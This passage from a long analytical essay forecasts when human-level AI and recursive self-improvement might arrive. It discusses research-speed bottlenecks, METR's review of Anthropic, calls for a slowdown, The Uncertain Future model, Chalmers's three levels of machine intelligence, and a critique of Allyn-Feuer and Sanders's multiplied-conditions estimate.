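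In May, Clark gave a 30% chance that a system would train a more powerful successor without human involvement by 2027, and 60% by the end of 2028. By October he considered 2027 the most likely year, citing TasteVal and recent progress in mathematics. TasteVal's problems are narrow, so they are weak evidence for expecting the entire process to be automated a year earlier.

### Why a quarter of the work need not add a quarter to the speed

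Suppose a research project takes 40 days. The team spends 10 days writing code, 6 planning experiments and interpreting the results, and 24 waiting for the experiments to run. AI then takes over the coding, which is a quarter of the project.

| Change | Days | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes the code instantly | 30 | 1.33 times |
| The same, but people need 5 days to check the code | 35 | 1.14 times |
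| The same, but the computers are free no earlier than before | 40 | unchanged |
| Instant code, and experiments that need 2.3 times less computing | about 16 | 2.4 times |

Automating a quarter of the work could therefore increase the speed by a third or not at all. The last row uses the TasteVal figure and assumes that experiments needing less computing finish proportionately sooner. Better judgment could matter more than faster coding because experiments take up most of the 40 days. The example also assumes that the amount of work stays fixed. If Claude mostly leads extra tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, its share of the work rises without shortening any existing project.

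Anthropic's figures show such a bottleneck. The company's agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* Making the agents infinitely fast would therefore shorten a session by only about a fifth. Setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. People can partly avoid the delay by running several agents at once, and by August the agents were working six times as many hours as the people directing them.

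### Whether progress has sped up

To produce the estimate that changed Lifland's forecast, METR's researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to staff and to unreleased models' results. The doubling they found applies to well-defined tasks and compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives their range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing had not caused the acceleration, and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty.

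In September, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. The two findings are compatible. If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the added speed, Anthropic would have reached 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI would then have multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2), which is less than a doubling. The same calculation gives about 1.2 and 2.1 at the ends of METR's range.

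A self-improvement loop can add this much speed without sustaining itself. In Yudkowsky's chain reaction, if each improvement leads to an average of 0.4 more, the total gain is about 1.7 times the original. An explosion requires an average of 1. The comparison is rough because later rounds of improvement may not have taken effect yet, but 0.4 is fairly close to the corresponding figure of 0.56 calculated by Cunningham and colleagues. AI has therefore begun to speed up its own development, but probably not enough for that development to keep going without people and more computers.

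In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were right, they could be consistent with the smaller overall gain, because a company that does 45% of its work 12 times as fast and the rest at the old pace is 1.7 times as fast overall.

METR's figure could be too high, because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check and because the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't investigate much further, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. According to his summary in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR's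 view is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that progress could accelerate further by default.

### The prospectus

Anthropic has also discussed self-improvement in documents for investors. In its prospectus for a stock-market listing, published on 26 October, it predicted that AI would transform every sector of the economy more than industrialization had, as KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) reports. A week later it added new warnings, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) translates at length. Anthropic wrote that it had in the past been slow to notice large increases in its research speed. It also wrote that, based on internal measurements and expectations for its next models, it might soon meet its own policy's definition of explosive progress driven by AI. It said it had concluded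 that no existing model met the definition, and that it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models without effective human oversight.

Such a warning is weak evidence about timing. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they have reason to include events that may never happen, and warning about this one also advertises the product. Anthropic's admission that it might notice late is more informative, because it is embarrassing for a company that promises to monitor for this. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as putting self-improvement at the core of the business plan, because Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it.

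### Deliberate slowdown

How strong the loop becomes also depends on whether people choose to slow it. In July, more than 1,100 researchers at the leading AI companies asked governments to prepare ways of slowing development in case automated research began to outpace them. In a September paper, 22 authors including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki asked states to pass laws to prevent an intelligence explosion. They cited tentative extrapolations that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. That month Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that the industry must improve its models more slowly.

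OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. After another security incident in September, it paused training and other tool-using work with its most capable models, and it later shelved a release planned for October. But METR's review of Anthropic, which covered the weeks before and after Amodei's essay, found development running at about twice its old speed. Anthropic released new models on 9 November. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

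Vinge thought a ban would only hand the technology to someone else. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, described a similar problem in the July statement, that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Governments can still act quickly. In June, American export controls forced Anthropic to disable two of its most capable models overnight. The controls stopped people from using the models, which is much easier than stopping research that a company can do in private.

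A slowdown has to be long or severe to change whether people live to see the singularity. A two-week pause delays it by about two weeks, or less if researchers use the pause to prepare the next training run. Suppose human-level AI would otherwise arrive in 2042, the date from AI Impacts' latest survey. Halving the speed of progress from 2026 would postpone it to 2058, when a person aged 30 in 2026 would be 62. To postpone it beyond 2081, when that person would turn 85, governments and companies would have to hold progress below about 30% of its expected pace for 55 years.

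## Combining both routes into one estimate

A probability distribution gives the chance that human-level AI will have arrived by each year. Unlike a single date such as 2045, it shows how surprised the forecaster would be if human-level AI arrived in 2035 or 2090. It can also account for the chance that a war stops the research or that genetic enhancement speeds it up.

### The Uncertain Future

The Singularity Institute built an early tool for making such a distribution, a web application in which visitors entered their own beliefs. Seven people developed it, mainly in the summer of 2008, according to the institute's *Uncertain Future*. The institute announced the tool's release in December 2009.

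In *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (2009), Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues explained why they rejected the usual methods. Extending a trend fails when the conditions behind it change. Detailed stories about the future fail because so many things can vary. A huge number of stories are possible, yet the best-known futurists each tell only one. Even experts put too much confidence in a specific story that is easy to picture.

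This mistake can be large. If a story depends on five independent developments, each 70% likely, the chance that all five happen is only 17%. Rayhawk and colleagues reported that many users gave less than half of their total probability to the future they considered their main scenario.

The application asked four main questions, which The Uncertain Future's *Visualizing "The Future According to You"* lists:

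1. Is human-level AI possible in principle?
2. How long will it take if there is no catastrophe and no brain-boosting?
3. What if a nuclear war or another catastrophe interrupts the research?
4. What if brain-boosting methods speed it up?

Users gave separate estimates for how long Moore's law would last, how much computation a model of the brain would need, and how much scientific understanding and brain scanning it would take to build one. They could also allow for AI that did not copy the brain. The methods for enhancing human intelligence included iterated embryo selection. Experts' estimates appeared beside the entry boxes, so users could borrow a figure for a subject they knew nothing about, such as nuclear risk.

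### Why most inputs were log-normal

In most cases users entered a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal bell curve. This suits errors that multiply, such as being uncertain about the brain's computing capacity by "a factor of ten either way", while a normal distribution suits errors that add up, such as "ten years either way". A log-normal distribution also needs a zero point, below which values have zero probability. When the quantity was a calendar year, The Uncertain Future set this point at 1950.

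Suppose a visitor in 2009 gave human-level AI a median date of 2050, a hundred years after the zero point, and that interval is uncertain by a factor of 1.3 either way. About two-thirds of the probability then falls between 2027 and 2080, a range that extends further after the median than before it. If no such AI exists at the end of 2026, the visitor should remove the probability given to earlier dates and scale up the rest.

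| AI by | Estimate in 2009 | Same estimate at the end of 2026, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% | 5% |
| 2040 | 34% | 22% |
| 2050 | 50% | 41% |
| 2060 | 64% | 57% |
| 2070 | 76% | 71% |

The median moves from 2050 to 2055, although the visitor has learned only that AI has not arrived yet. A forecaster can therefore push a predicted date back a little without acting in bad faith.

The probability that human-level AI is possible at all scales the whole distribution. If the visitor put it at 90%, the 2009 estimate for 2070 would fall from 76% to 68%.

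### How the model joined the routes

The application combined the answers in a Bayes net, a model that specifies which quantities affect which others and how strongly. It ran each possible future until human-level AI arrived, a catastrophe happened or the year reached 2070. The model treated genetic enhancement, the biological route, only as a way to speed up AI research, so enhancement could not end a run by itself.

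The designers admitted that they had treated a user's uncertainties as independent when many are not. For example, if a working copy of a brain must include every neuron, it will need both more computing and better scanning. Independent errors partly cancel. If two inputs are each uncertain by a factor of ten, their product is uncertain by a factor of about 26 when the errors are independent, but by a factor of 100 when they always go in the same direction. The model therefore gave too little probability to very early AI and to long stagnation.

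It also assumed that enhanced people would speed up AI research but would not affect the risk of catastrophe or the pace of further enhancement. These omissions skew the estimate in opposite directions, because smarter scientists could improve embryo selection but could also design more dangerous weapons.

Even a simplified model is a useful check. If its result differs greatly from the user's overall impression, at least one of them is wrong. Two people who disagree about the date can also use the model to find out which input they disagree about.

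### Chalmers's three steps

Chalmers divided the forecast differently in 2010, into three levels of machine intelligence:

| Level | Definition | When, unless something prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| AI | at least as intelligent as an average person | within centuries |
| AI+ | more intelligent than the most intelligent person | within decades of AI |
| AI++ | as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse | within decades of AI+ |

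He called these timescales conservative and thought "within years" would be reasonable for the last two steps. Disasters, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention could stop the process at any point. He would have been surprised by human-level AI within three decades (before about 2040), but he put the chance of it before 2100 at more than one-half.

Chalmers's "within centuries" is an upper limit and is compatible with 2060, though Prinz (2013), in a reply to Chalmers, took the timescale to mean that superintelligence would not come within the lifetime of anyone now alive. A child born in 2026 turns 85 in 2111. If each of the last two steps takes twenty years, that child will see superintelligence by then only if human-level AI arrives by 2071. If each takes two years, human-level AI can arrive as late as 2107.

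Chalmers also considered genetic enhancement, but suspected it would be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion. Biological brains are slow, and their architecture may limit how much anyone can improve them, so he expected machines to overtake even enhanced people at some point.

### A worked example for 2070

The example below estimates the chance that either route produces a singularity by 2070. All four inputs are invented.

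- Human-level AI arrives by 2060 (0.6), and strong self-improvement follows within ten years (0.5). The chance of both is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.
- Large genetic gains are in use by 2040 (0.2), and the children born with them have a decisive effect by 2070 (0.3). The chance of both is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

If the routes are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.70 × 0.94, or about 0.66, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.34. Adding 0.30 and 0.06 would give 0.36, which double-counts the cases where both succeed.

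The inputs for the genetic route are generous, because even in the faster timeline for iterated embryo selection, the first children would turn 25 in 2065, leaving them only five years to have a decisive effect.

The next table changes one input at a time. Its ranges are also invented, and they are wider where the evidence is weaker.

| Input | Range | Total chance by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI by 2060 | 0.4 to 0.9 | 25% to 48% |
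| Strong self-improvement within ten years | 0.1 to 0.9 | 12% to 57% |
| Large genetic gains in use by 2040 | 0.02 to 0.4 | 30% to 38% |
| Decisive effect from those children by 2070 | 0.02 to 0.6 | 30% to 38% |

Self-improvement matters most because so little is known about it. Estimates of the returns to AI research in 2026 fell on both sides of the level needed for runaway growth. Removing the genetic route lowers the total only from 34% to 30%, but that route would deserve more weight in a forecast for 2100, when children born in 2040 could have worked for 35 years.

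### Why the routes are not independent

A large war could destroy both chip factories and fertility laboratories, and a government alarmed by one technology might also ban the other. How much these shared risks change the combined estimate depends on whether the figures used to calculate it already account for them.

If 0.30 and 0.06 are correct as they stand, the total must lie between 0.30, if the genetic route succeeds only when AI does too, and 0.36, if the two never succeed together. But the forecaster may have assumed peaceful decades when estimating both figures. If there is also a 20% chance of a war or ban that stops both routes, the total for independent routes falls from 0.34 to 0.8 × 0.34, or 0.27. Including such events in the inputs is therefore more important than working out exactly how the routes are related.

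The genetic route also overlaps with AI because enhanced researchers would mainly speed up AI research, as they did in the Singularity Institute's model. If they doubled its speed from 2065, the field would do ten years' work by 2070. They would therefore bring human-level AI by 2070 only if it would otherwise have arrived between 2070 and 2075. If there is a 5% chance of that, and a 20% chance that the enhanced researchers exist, they add at most one percentage point to the total, compared with four in the independent calculation. Even one point is too high, since the first cohort would be far too small to double the speed of a whole field.

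### A chain of ten conditions

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied many more conditions and got a far lower figure. Ari Allyn-Feuer ran AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders worked at OpenAI. They entered the paper in an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at about 10% to 45%.

Under their strict definition, transformative AGI must do nearly all human work for less than $25 an hour, including the cost of any robot body, and must already be in use on a large scale. An AI that wrote best-selling books and well-cited scientific papers would not qualify if it cost too much to run. In the table, each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold, and the last column shows the product of the probabilities so far.

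| Condition, by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not prevent it | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
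| War does not prevent it | 70% | 0.47% |
| A pandemic does not prevent it | 90% | 0.42% |
| A depression does not prevent it | 95% | 0.40% |

The cost condition lowers the result most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 5,000 times Kurzweil's highest figure. At 2023 prices, an AGI that needed that much computing would cost about $1 million an hour, so the cost would have to fall about 40,000-fold. They expected hardware to become at most about a hundred times more efficient within 15 years, and thought the rest of the reduction would have to come from software that needed less computing than the brain. Unlike Kurzweil, they did not assume that prices would keep falling quickly, so their result depends heavily on their estimate of the brain's computing.

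The learning condition matters because trial and error in the real world is slow. An AI chef that improves after each soufflé can't bake a hundred in a row any faster than a human chef can. If AGI had to learn every profession that way, it might need twenty or thirty years of training after its invention. To meet the deadline, it would have to learn from simulations, recordings of people at work, or many copies practising at once.

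They supported their caution with examples of slow progress. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have mapped the connections between them, yet a decade of work had not produced a simulated worm that could crawl or eat. In 2016 Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, but in 2022 radiologists were in short supply worldwide.

### Whether long chains understate the chance

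Multiplying the probabilities of ten conditions gives only 11% if each is 80% likely, and 35% if each is 90% likely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that any framework of this kind is "almost fated to produce low odds". The result is sound only if every condition is necessary and each probability is estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions are met.

In the forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, a critic argued that success in one area can make up for failure in another. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed, and a more capable AI could manage with cruder robots. The critic compared the paper's method to estimating the chance that the sum of five normally distributed quantities is above its average by requiring every quantity to be above its own average. That gives one in 32, but the correct answer is one-half.

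The critic also objected that a war or a depression would delay AGI rather than make it impossible. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AGI would arrive in 2035 if nothing went wrong, and each of five possible setbacks has a 30% chance of happening and would delay it by three years. The chance of avoiding all five is 17%. But AGI would arrive after 2043 only if at least three of them happened, so the chance of meeting the 2043 deadline is 84%.

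Sanders replied that the figures already covered only events severe enough to push AGI past 2043, and that if AGI came by then, it would probably come near the end of the period. His answer holds in the example if AGI would otherwise arrive in 2041, because a single setback is then enough to miss the deadline, and 17% is correct. But his answer depends on the first five conditions being as unlikely as he and Allyn-Feuer think. If AGI is easier than that, there is more time to spare, and the events behind the last five conditions are also less likely to delay it past 2043.

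The chain also includes five possible setbacks but no unexpected help, such as a crash government programme. If such help had a 3% chance of producing transformative AGI by 2043 when it would otherwise be late, the total would still be low, but it would rise more than eightfold, from 0.4% to about 3.4%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders offer three defences of the method. First, they say their conditions apply to any AI design that runs on silicon chips. Second, they say they did adjust each probability for the earlier conditions. For example, they would have given much lower odds for the growth in chip production if they had not assumed that AGI was on its way. Third, they list 20 futures without transformative AGI and two with it, which suggests that 9% might be a neutral starting point. They admit that a list with the numbers reversed would suggest 91%, so this defence supports neither side.

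As Sanders suggested in the discussion, the main disagreement is about how quickly AI will improve itself. If AI speeds up research early, it makes several of the technical conditions more likely at once.

### Which conditions look different in 2026

The algorithms now look much more promising. In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that GPT-4 had little ability to plan or reflect. By early 2026, the best systems could complete some software tasks that take a skilled person more than a working day. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also wrote that GPT-4 could not learn continuously. That criticism still applies, since Bostrom made it about the systems of 2026.

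Faster learning looks more likely for work that a computer can check, because many copies of an AI system can practise it in parallel. Parallel practice helps much less with choosing a research question or with teaching children to swim, an example Sanders used in the discussion.

The brain-based cost estimate has also become less convincing. At $1 million an hour, one AI agent working 2,000 hours a year would cost $2 billion. Anthropic could not afford one such agent for each member of staff, yet its agents already work far more hours than the people directing them. These agents fall short of human-level AI, so they don't prove that AGI will be cheap. But they already do hours of skilled work with far less computing than a human mind would need according to the estimate.

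One piece of supporting evidence has reversed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that if informed investors had expected transformative AGI soon, they would have valued Anthropic at far more than $4.1 billion. By late 2026, the company's purchase commitments and leases alone were about $900 billion, more than 200 times that valuation. These commitments cover much more than one model, so they do not refute the paper's related prediction that nobody would spend $1 trillion on a single model by 2030.

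The political conditions look no easier after the training pauses, export controls and calls for a slowdown in 2026. The recent advances were mostly in software, so they are weak evidence about cheap robots.

If the first three probabilities rise to 90%, 70% and 60% and the other seven stay the same, the total becomes 3.9%, nearly ten times the original. If the definition also excludes physical work, the robot condition no longer applies and the total becomes 6.6%.

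Even the original 0.4% estimate is little guide to whether people alive today will see transformative AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider it rather likely by 2100, when a child born in 2026 will be 74.
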